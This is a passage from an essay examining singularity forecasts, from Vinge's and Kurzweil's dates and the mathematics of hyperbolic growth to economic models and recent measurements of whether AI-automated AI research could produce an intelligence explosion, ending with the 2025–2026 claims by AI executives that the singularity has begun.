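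He also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, the hardware of 1992 was up to ten billion times too weak. In that case, he expected hardware performance to start levelling off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the increasingly complex design work. Hardware has kept improving, so that sign of failure did not appear. But better hardware doesn't show that a superhuman mind will follow, and Vinge gave no test for deciding whether one exists, so people could still disagree after 2030 about whether he was right.

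### A billion times all human intelligence

In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) says the singularity will come when technical progress is too fast for "unenhanced" human intelligence to follow. He sets the date at 2045 because he predicts that the machine intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation from his book:

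- All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
- In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing, which buys at least 10²⁶, as much as all human brains.
- In the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. The same yearly spending then buys 10³⁵, a billion times the human total.

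The curve in this calculation passes 10³⁵ and keeps rising without becoming infinite at any date, so the date of the singularity depends on the choice of a billion as the multiplier. Kurzweil considers the events of the early 2030s too small a change to be the singularity. AI Impacts finds no clear reason to wait for a multiplier of a billion, since the machines built each year would already match all of humanity by the early 2030s. A multiplier of a thousand or a million would put the date between then and 2045.

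The calculation also requires much faster growth than the yearly doubling that Kurzweil gives for computing. Getting from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes 30 doublings. If the first figure is for 2032, those doublings must happen within 13 years, or about one every five months. With yearly doublings, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ until 2062.

Kurzweil expects progress to speed up, but his rule is that its rate doubles every decade, which does not make it infinite at any date. One of his examples can suggest otherwise. He equates the whole twentieth century with twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, and says the next twenty years' worth would take 14 years and the twenty after that only seven. If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many would fit into 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. Doubling the rate every decade instead gives intervals of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years,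 and their sum grows without limit. The example can mislead because the first two intervals are nearly the same under both rules.

### Is 2045 on schedule?

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still expects the singularity around 2045. He calls the word a metaphor and says that rates of change will not become infinite. He uses it to mean that people can't comprehend so radical a shift with their present intelligence, but he says they will enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt as it happens. In a 2024 profile in the NZ Herald, he used a graph of the computing power a dollar buys to explain why the singularity was only 20 years away. *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his statements from 2022 to 2025, includes his claim that this figure has risen 75 quadrillion times since 1939, which works out to a doubling about every 18 months.

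The figures in Kurzweil's 2024 book suggest that computing power per dollar has grown more slowly than he described in 2005, although the book says "we have kept on schedule". After adjusting for inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, a doubling about every 16 months. The yearly doubling he described in 2005 would have multiplied it about 260,000 times over the same 18 years. If the 16-month pace continues, the gain that yearly doubling would have produced by 2045 will arrive around 2058.

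Kurzweil could reply that software has also improved, and he does count software gains on top of hardware. Those gains may well have made up the difference, but then the price of hardware no longer determines the date.

Kurzweil's description of 2045 has also varied. In Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, people multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. In the 2024 book, they gain millions of times the computing power of their biology. With yearly doublings, people should reach a level a thousand times lower ten years earlier, yet the date stayed the same. Perhaps he means both numbers as "enormously", but then 2045 is also much less exact than it looks.

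### From a failed model to an undefined world

These dates refer to three different kinds of event.

| Reading | What happens on the date | Examples | What would move the date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divergence | A quantity in an equation becomes infinite | The 1960 population equation; Solomonoff's infinity point | A different growth law or starting size |
| Threshold | A finite quantity passes a chosen level | Vinge's superhuman intelligence; Kurzweil's billionfold | A different level or growth rate |
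| Prediction horizon | An observer's forecasts stop being useful | Vinge's stone wall; Kurzweil's limit of comprehension | Better data or models, or a later observer |

Vinge and Kurzweil both use a threshold to get a date, and both explain why the date matters with a prediction horizon, the point beyond which forecasts fail. The threshold and the horizon need not coincide, because forecasts could fail long before anyone builds a superhuman mind, or remain useful for some purposes afterwards.

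The idea that reality itself has no description after the date is much stronger than any of these readings. The argument for it is that our models give no answer after that point, but this limit applies to the world only if the model is exactly true, and leaves out nothing that matters, all the way to the critical time. A blow-up is a good reason to doubt this assumption. The 1960 population equation, for example, has no sensible value after 13 November 2026, but the world still had more than 8 billion people the next day.

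Some physicists think the singularities in general relativity may be real, but that theory has passed many other tests, and a curve fitted to computer prices has no comparable support.

If the models merely give bad answers, the argument is weaker still. Transpolitica quotes an 1873 essay in which the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used "singular points" for situations where a tiny influence has a huge effect, such as a rock balanced on a mountainside. If a deviation too small to measure decides which of two valleys the rock rolls into, nobody can predict which it will be, but the rock still rolls into one of them. Transpolitica also imagines a nuclear bomb that goes off when a radioactive atom decays. Anyone can predict that the explosion will be devastating, even though nobody can predict when it will happen. In the same way, Vinge can be confident of an enormous change without knowing what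 it will be like.

### A horizon that moves

The distance to a prediction horizon depends on how fast errors grow. Suppose a forecast starts with an error of 5%, the error doubles every two years, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 100%. The forecast then stays useful for a little under nine years. One made in 2026 fails in 2035, and one made in 2030 fails in 2039. Halving the initial error adds two years.

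If the world starts to change faster and errors double every six months, the horizon shrinks to about two years. Vinge may have noticed something like this among science fiction writers, who had once placed unknowable futures millions of years away but by 1993 found even interplanetary civilisations too far ahead to imagine realistically. But a horizon two years away still moves forward every day, so nobody ever reaches it.

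The best mathematical version of Vinge's stone wall, a fixed date that nobody can forecast past, requires change to speed up hyperbolically. Steady exponential growth doesn't produce it. Suppose the forecasting error doubles each time the time left before some date is halved. With the same starting error, a forecaster 40 years before the date can make useful forecasts up to two years before it, and a forecaster 20 years before the date can do so up to one year before it, but nobody can forecast beyond it.

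The horizon also differs between observers at the same time. Kurzweil's definition concerns unenhanced people, so enhanced people might follow events well. Solomonoff expected forecasting to improve, because very intelligent machines would have better models and more computing power for predicting the results of social action. He also saw limits, such as predictions that stop being true once people hear them. Still, superhuman intelligence could push some prediction horizons further away.

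### When very fast is as good as infinite

There is still a good reason to talk about a point. Solomonoff asks the reader to imagine that relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers had all arrived in a single year. Any one of them might take a person years to understand. If technology already changes too fast for people to learn about it, pass laws or correct mistakes, they have lost control of events, and it makes little difference to them whether it changes ten times faster still or infinitely fast.

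How well this works depends on the growth law. Suppose a society needs four years to respond to a doubling of its technology. Under hyperbolic growth with ε = 1, the next doubling takes half the time left before the critical time, so the society falls behind eight years before that date. The critical time is then a fair guide to when life changes, even though the real quantity never becomes infinite. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, so a society that can cope with one can cope with the next.

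Perhaps people can only absorb a fixed number of new things a year, however advanced they already are. Then even exponential growth eventually overwhelms them. If the twentieth century's progress equals twenty years at the rate of 2000, and the rate doubles every decade, as Kurzweil estimates, then from about 2043 each year will bring as much progress as the whole twentieth century. This is a better argument for a singularity in the mid-2040s than a billionfold increase in computing, because it is about what people can follow.

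Even so, nothing special happens in 2043. The same rule gives a twentieth century's worth of progress every four years in 2023 and every two years in 2033. The figures are also hard to believe, because they imply that the world made two twentieth centuries' worth of progress between 2000 and 2021. World product grew about thirteenfold between 1913 and 2000, but only doubled between 2000 and 2019. Output is a crude measure of technology, but it is hard to think of a measure outside computing that would support Kurzweil's claim.

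### The same curve from every point

The technology writer Kevin Kelly objects, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, that an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it. On an ordinary graph, a quantity that doubles every year is at 0.1% of its final height ten years before the end, so the curve looks flat for most of the graph and then shoots up. If the graph is extended by ten years, the part that looked steep becomes flat and a new steep part appears at the end. Kelly says Benjamin Franklin could have drawn such a graph in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then, and he calls the singularity a "traveling mirage". In 2026 the neuroscientist Anil Seth made the same point in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, warning against treating the feeling of being at a critical point as evidence.

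Kelly also criticises a chart from Kurzweil's book, which plots major events in biological and technological evolution on two logarithmic axes. The blogger Kevin Drum extended its straight line to the present and found that the singularity was happening now. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) calls the extension invalid because time on the chart is measured backwards on a logarithmic scale. Kelly had already explained that such a graph always puts a singularity at its zero point, so both agree that the chart can't supply a date.

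Kurzweil accepts that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, but says its effects differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 and then to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took much interest. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million at the same percentage rate, with far greater consequences. This is a good reply because, although the curve had no special point, the number of people in the world is limited, and the network had become large enough to reach many of them.

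It also means that the evidence for a date must come from outside the curve. Anyone can look back and see when the internet began to affect most people. Kurzweil has no comparable evidence that society changes when machines reach a billion times human intelligence, rather than when they equal it or reach a million times. His reply ends by agreeing with Kelly that the singularity is "not a discrete event".

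Kelly's objection applies to Kurzweil only to the extent that his trend is exponential. It doesn't apply to hyperbolic growth, which looks different from different points because its doubling times get shorter.

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, doubts that the exponential will last. He argues that an apparent exponential is the early part of an S-curve, and he puts the singularity at the curve's midpoint. The slowdown is hard to predict. At 1% of its ceiling, a quantity on the simplest S-curve grows only 1% more slowly than an exponential, yet the midpoint is less than seven doubling times away, or under nine years if the doubling time is 16 months.

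Kurzweil agrees that an exponential can be extended only if there are new technologies to sustain it. He argues that one S-curve follows another, as transistors followed vacuum tubes, and he expects something else to follow transistors. The record since 1939 is good evidence that the trend can survive the limits of a single technology, but it can't show that a successor will always be available. Solomonoff acknowledged this in 1985, writing that for technologies nobody had yet discovered there was only "faith based on performance of the past".

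An S-curve never reaches infinity, but it may only slightly delay the date when growth crosses a threshold. If the ceiling is twice the threshold, the S-curve crosses the threshold one doubling time later than the exponential would. If the ceiling is below the threshold, the S-curve never crosses it. To choose between these outcomes, Modis and Kurzweil would need to know the ceiling's height, and the early part of the curve contains almost no information about that.

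### Crossing without noticing

Kelly also thinks that nobody would notice a great transition from inside it. He gives the example of language, which he thinks developed so gradually that the first people to talk wouldn't have known they were doing anything new. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports a similar comparison that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in 2026. Someone who falls into a large black hole crosses its event horizon and is cut off from the rest of the universe for ever, but to them "everything still seems the same as before".

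Bostrom's comparison is about losing the ability to go back, while Vinge's wall is about being unable to see ahead. Either can happen without the other. People might clearly foresee a disaster they cannot stop, or be unable to predict next year but still be free to change course.

If Bostrom is right, how dramatic a day looks is no evidence of whether the crossing has happened. Physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon should be from its mass, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI. Naming the day would require knowing which choices were open the day before and closed by the day after. That depends on what people could have done later, so even historians might only be able to narrow the date down to a period of years.

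## AI research done by AI: when feedback gives a blow-up and when it does not

Vinge expected superhuman minds to design still better ones, as I. J. Good had in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in Sandberg).

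Good's conclusion doesn't follow without a further assumption, because "better" might mean only slightly better. Suppose each machine designs a better successor, but every improvement is half the size of the one before. If the first improvement is worth one unit, the rest are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the total never exceeds two units and there is no explosion. Good's argument therefore needs a growth law that specifies how large each improvement is and how long it takes.

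### Good's argument as a growth law

Most recent models start from a law by the economist Charles Jones, who had criticised Kremer's equation:

dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing. R is research effort and δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles progress, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the easy ones run out.

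If a fixed number of people do the research, R is constant and the feedback exponent ε is −β. The percentage growth rate then falls as the software improves.

Now let the software do the research. If an artificial researcher needs half as much computing as before, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research effort is then R = CA, where C is the amount of computing, and substituting this gives

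dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The feedback exponent is now λ − β, which is positive only if the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. Each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles efficiency r times. When r is above 1, a doubling of effort produces more than enough extra researchers for the next doubling, but when r is below 1 it produces too few and growth slows.

Automation therefore restores the link between economic growth and the number of researchers, which broke when richer parents stopped having more children. Better software can increase the number of AI researchers the same day. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's computing could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands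 of researchers.

The table shows how long it takes to reach a given number of efficiency doublings if β = 1 and the first doubling takes one year.

| Doublings | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 5 | 3.9 years | 5 years | 6.7 years |
| 10 | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 13 | 6.5 years | 13 years | 34 years |
| Infinitely many | 7.7 years | never | never |

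With λ = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings take 7.7 years in total. With λ = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. The software still improves without limit, but its growth rate keeps falling.

Suppose the best possible software is 13 doublings, or about 8,000 times, more efficient than today's. With λ = 1.2, efficiency reaches that ceiling after 6.5 years, more than a year before the critical time. The last doubling takes ten weeks, and then growth stops. People living through this would see the growth law change drastically twice, but efficiency would never become infinite.

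The λ of 1.2 keeps the arithmetic simple, but economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. A value above 1 would mean that researchers working at the same time help each other more than they get in each other's way. The same r of 1.2 is possible with λ = 1 and β = 0.83, which makes the series add up to 9.2 years, or with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.42, which makes it add up to 17.8 years. So r determines whether there is a critical time, but r and the present growth rate aren't enough to calculate when it is.

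This law also differs from what Good described, because A measures how efficiently AI works, not how intelligent it is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord of Oxford University, calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But the law may overstate the explosion, because it assumes that enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that on this assumption some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

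### How long each round takes

In the growth law, improvement is continuous, but AI companies improve their systems in rounds. They design a model, train it, and use it to help design the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a blow-up is possible.

If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite, however fast the gains grow. For example, if each round adds the square of the current level, which would be hyperbolic growth in continuous time, the result is doubly exponential growth. In the terms of Aghion, Jones and Jones, that is a Type I explosion, which has no critical time. A Type II explosion requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. This is possible if each round takes half as long as the last, but not if the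 rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, because those times add up to infinity.

Bellina and colleagues raised a similar objection to the population equation, where yearly steps made little practical difference. Steps matter more here because they are long compared with the predicted doubling times. According to Chan and colleagues, training a leading model can take three months or more, while the thirteenth doubling in the example above takes ten weeks. To sustain that growth, each training run would have to deliver more than one doubling, or companies would have to find a faster way to improve their models. They can already improve a finished model repeatedly with further training, and more efficient methods would shorten the first run, but nobody knows the limits of either approach.

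Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. He sketches a path on which AI progress is exponential at first, at a speed set by human researchers. Growth accelerates while AI shortens the rounds, settles into a much faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and then levels off at some ceiling. This path has no critical time. Ord assumes that each round improves the software by the same percentage, which may be wrong, but the argument against a blow-up doesn't depend on that.

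### Measuring the returns to research

If efficiency has grown at a steady percentage rate, r is easy to calculate. Dividing the growth law by A gives a growth rate of δR^λ/A^β. This is constant only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, so λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A. Therefore

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

and there is no need to know λ and β separately.

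*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r using round numbers. It uses an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was. Staff at the leading companies and the computing used for experiments have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.

Tadepalli collects the more careful estimates. Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, published those by Ho and Whitfill (2025). Forethought, a research group, published one by Eth and Davidson (2025) and another by Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The oldest estimate is by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), who studied chess programs.

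| Estimate | What it measures | Central r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in AI fields | not given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running AI on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

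Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges run from below 1 to above it. Only the language-model estimate is clearly above 1. Language models are the most relevant field, but their algorithmic progress is hard to measure. Researchers usually calculate it as whatever improvement the growth in computing doesn't explain, and companies have published little about how much computing they have used since 2024.

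Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stays within the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation, provided nothing else got in the way. In the simple growth law, growth reaches ten times its starting rate when nine tenths of the time to the blow-up has passed. If progress reached that pace after 1.5 years, the blow-up would come only two months later, so the law would have to break down before then. Davidson and Houlden, who allow for limits to efficiency, give a 60% chance that once AI can fully automate AI research, more than three years of progress at the current pace will happen in one year.

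The most serious objection to these forecasts is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, and software can't double the number of chips. If research effort depends equally on the number of researchers and the computing available for experiments, as in R = √(researchers × computing), doubling the researchers with computing fixed raises effort by only 41%. The feedback exponent then becomes λ/2 − β, and growth accelerates only if r is above 2. None of the central estimates in the table is that high.

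We don't know whether research works like this. Chan and colleagues report that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and they may get better at it.

Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models (about 2.5 times a year) than for small ones (1.5 times). If that pattern continues, a company that invented years' worth of algorithms in a month might have to wait for more chips to benefit from them.

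### Work that still needs people

The cases so far assume that AI does all the research or none of it. Aghion, Jones and Jones emphasise that explosive growth requires full automation, because the tasks that machines can't do eventually hold back everything else. If a tenth of research tasks need people, and every task is needed in fixed proportion, a company does best by putting all its people on that tenth. Research then goes at most ten times as fast as before, however many artificial researchers the company runs.

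The limit is less strict if more of one task can partly make up for less of another. In Tadepalli's model, research effort can never exceed

L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of people, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily tasks substitute for each other. At σ = 0 this is the tenfold limit just described. At σ = 0.61, which Tadepalli takes from a model by Epoch AI, automating 90% of tasks allows research to go about 370 times as fast. Either way the limit is finite, and continued acceleration requires α to keep rising.

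Tadepalli's main result is that an explosion can happen even if the share of tasks left for people never reaches zero, so long as that share shrinks fast enough. AI must become more efficient quickly enough, which is the familiar r > 1, and it must also take over new tasks quickly enough, which requires a similar ratio to exceed 1. Both conditions are necessary because people remain the bottleneck if AI only becomes more efficient, while taking over tasks without efficiency gains only spreads the same computing over more work.

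To estimate the second ratio, Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the AI completes in half of its attempts. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the research work still left to people. He counts only the 46% of growth in the horizon that another study attributes to better software. He estimates the ratio at 3.45, well above 1, but with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

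The 60% looks high because METR needs to time people on its tasks, so months-long projects will make up a smaller share of its collection than of a real laboratory's work. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work. Combining that 30% with his other central figures would still give a ratio of about 1.4.

Efficiency is closer to its threshold, at 1.07. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends mainly on how fast AI is becoming more efficient, which he puts at about 1.5 to 7.5 times a year. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. His model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training,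 so it can't be used to answer the objection about chips.

### Several feedback loops together

Hardware research can speed up too, and a growing economy can pay for more of everything. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in one model, in which progress in one field helps research in others.

A made-up example shows why this matters. Let X be the quality of software and Y the quality of chips, with

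dX/dt = X^0.7 Y^0.4 and dY/dt = Y^0.7 X^0.4

If either X or Y is fixed, growth in the other slows down. But if they start equal, they stay equal, and each grows at a rate proportional to X^1.1. This is the growth law with ε = 0.1, so both become infinite in finite time. With more fields, we can make a table of how strongly each field speeds up progress in itself and in the others. Growth blows up if the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1, and in the example of X and Y it is 1.1.

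In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that software research is fully automated, along with 5% of research in other fields. Output in the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. They also find that tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent a singularity if automation spreads fast enough.

This makes explosive growth easier to reach than a model of software alone suggests, and it suggests a way around the shortage of chips. But the simulation assumes that software research is fully automated from the start, which is the step most in doubt. The six years are also a critical time, so the model must stop holding by then. Loops that run through factories and power stations take longer than loops inside a computer, and the simulation's date depends on how much longer.

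The total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside investors finance most of what AI companies spend. Investors who expect future returns can pay for years of rapid growth even if AI has not earned the money, so the growth in chips is not yet good evidence that the economic loop works.

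### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the current feedback, with people still doing much of the work. Two of them say in a note for METR (2026) that they want to know whether to expect AI capabilities to accelerate.

Their calculation follows one cycle of the feedback loop. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. They assume r is 1, so each further doubling of efficiency requires doubling research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, then, a 4.5-point gain must double research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point, continuously compounded.

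Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. There was no clear evidence then that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is a gain of 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have required a nearly twelvefold increase.

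Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from people's own estimates. Engineering work is also only one input to research, so total effort rises by less than engineers' productivity does. For both reasons, the real figure is below 9%.

Other uncertainties work in the opposite direction. If r is 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold falls to about 8% per point, and the average gain of 9% exceeds it. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the current figure would be 17%, above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing. It is reasonable to conclude that the gains have not yet reached the threshold, but this depends on several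 numbers that could each be wrong by a factor of two. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, also say that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, although those from newer systems are probably getting close.

Even if the feedback passes the threshold, it might not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Perfecting that process doubles overall efficiency, after which AI can make no further improvement. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit. A new robot makes the harvest much faster until it has picked everything within reach, and then the pace drops again. Growth continues only if better robots keep arriving, built with the help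 of the apples already picked.

METR has studied AI research by AI in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, The Decoder reports. In the contest, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, an average gain of a little over 4% each. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimised version. AI agents have made only small contributions so far. The test is hard because most of the easy gains had already been found, but a self-sustaining loop would also have to find the hard ones.

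### A steeper exponential or a hyperbola?

AI has become more useful in AI research. By Anthropic's own count, which Chan and colleagues report, AI did 1% of the company's research and development with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers see this kind of change as the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as an improvement in tools, comparable to the move from paper to spreadsheets. The share of work that AI does can't show which view is right, because it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

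METR's time horizon comes closer to measuring speed. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every 196 days (95% interval 162 to 223). Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days (107 to 161), so the trend has probably become steeper. But under hyperbolic growth, doubling times must keep shrinking, and a single average for the years since 2023 doesn't show whether they have.

Nine doublings of 131 days each take a little over three years. Nine doublings would also fit into that period if the first took 193 days and each one after it took 0.9 times as long as the one before, with the last taking 83 days. The average would still be 131 days, but the horizon would become infinite about two years after the ninth doubling, whereas constant doubling times give no critical time. To tell the two cases apart, METR would need accurate doubling times for the beginning and end of the period separately. This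 is becoming harder because METR's longest tasks take people about 16 hours, and it can't reliably measure horizons beyond that.

A trend can also steepen without feedback. In Jones's law, if research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency ends up growing at r times that rate. When companies start hiring and buying chips faster, progress therefore moves to a steeper exponential, even if AI contributes nothing to the research. Staff at leading AI companies has been growing two- to threefold a year, and the computing used to train models four- to fivefold. If that growth stopped, an exponential that depended on it would slow down, while a self-sustaining acceleration would continue.

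Whether growth is exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. The rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, measured by the odds of winning, so strength has grown exponentially over the same years. A blow-up is harder to remove by changing the scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. But an AI's time horizon could become infinite without the AI becoming infinitely intelligent. An infinite horizon would mean that the AI never fails at tasks of the kind METR sets, though it might still be worse than people at learning something new.

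Rising growth rates don't imply a critical time either. In Ord's example, a measure grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would still be finite on every date. A curve that bends upwards on a logarithmic graph is therefore not necessarily a hyperbola.

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus devised several tests of whether the economy was approaching a singularity, by which he meant a large increase in growth. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) reports that the results suggested a singularity was not near, and notes that Nordhaus didn't separate growth that becomes infinite at a finite date from growth that doesn't. His tests also predate AI systems that can write most of a company's code, so they aren't evidence about what happens once AI does research.

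Kendiukhov's own model shows why a steady exponential is weak evidence against a later blow-up. In the model, people improve AI at a constant percentage rate until it is as intelligent as they are. AI then takes over the engineering, and its growth rate becomes proportional to its own intelligence, so ε jumps from 0 to 1. Kendiukhov's illustration uses processor speed, which doubles every 18 months, and assumes that people start 100 times ahead. AI catches up after ten years, and its intelligence becomes infinite about two years later. Growth during the first ten years is exactly exponential and gives no sign of the change. Processor speed is a poor measure of intelligence, however, and the model assumes the jump to ε = 1.

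A real takeover would probably be gradual, as Kendiukhov accepts, in which case some acceleration should show up early, though it might still lag behind the change that causes it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one for an epidemic. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that more than replace it. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, just as an epidemic can be growing while cases are still few. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, if it comes from more money and chips.

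The published measurements therefore support a steeper exponential since about 2023. They don't establish hyperbolic growth, but they cover too short a period and are too noisy to rule it out. Forecasters were similarly cautious. In a METR survey of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective computing (chips and better algorithms combined) would triple in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predictions) gave it 8%.

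The direct test would be to hold a company's staff and chips constant and see whether its software still improved at a rising rate. No company is likely to do that while competing with others. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. Outsiders could use those figures to estimate the answer. If algorithmic efficiency doubled faster and faster while staff and computing grew at a steady rate, that would be much better evidence of feedback than a steep graph alone.

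## “We are in the singularity”: the announcements of 2025 and 2026 and the charge of marketing

While researchers were trying to measure whether AI was speeding up its own development, some heads of AI companies announced that the singularity had already begun.

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". In July 2026 he said more bluntly on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*).

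Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has announced the singularity several times. In January 2026 he posted that we had entered the singularity and that 2026 was its year, according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. In July he replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post about recent advances in AI. On 22 November, according to the headline of El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he wrote "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity".

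Two days before the November post, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Musk did not name a model or give any evidence in the post, but he had called the proof a feat of superintelligence the day before.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was more cautious. In May 2026 he said that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity", which puts the singularity itself in the future. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) reports that he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at every kind of intellectual work, was possible within five years. He said its arrival would be "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times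 the speed".

### An event, a process or a new growth rate

Altman's essay never defines the singularity, and it describes it in three different ways.

Altman's essay opens by saying that we are "past the event horizon", which implies that we crossed it at some moment before June 2025. He doesn't say when that was, or what people could undo before it but can't undo now. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took him to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. But Altman concedes that the tools of 2025 differ from an AI that rewrites its own code unaided, and calls them only "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

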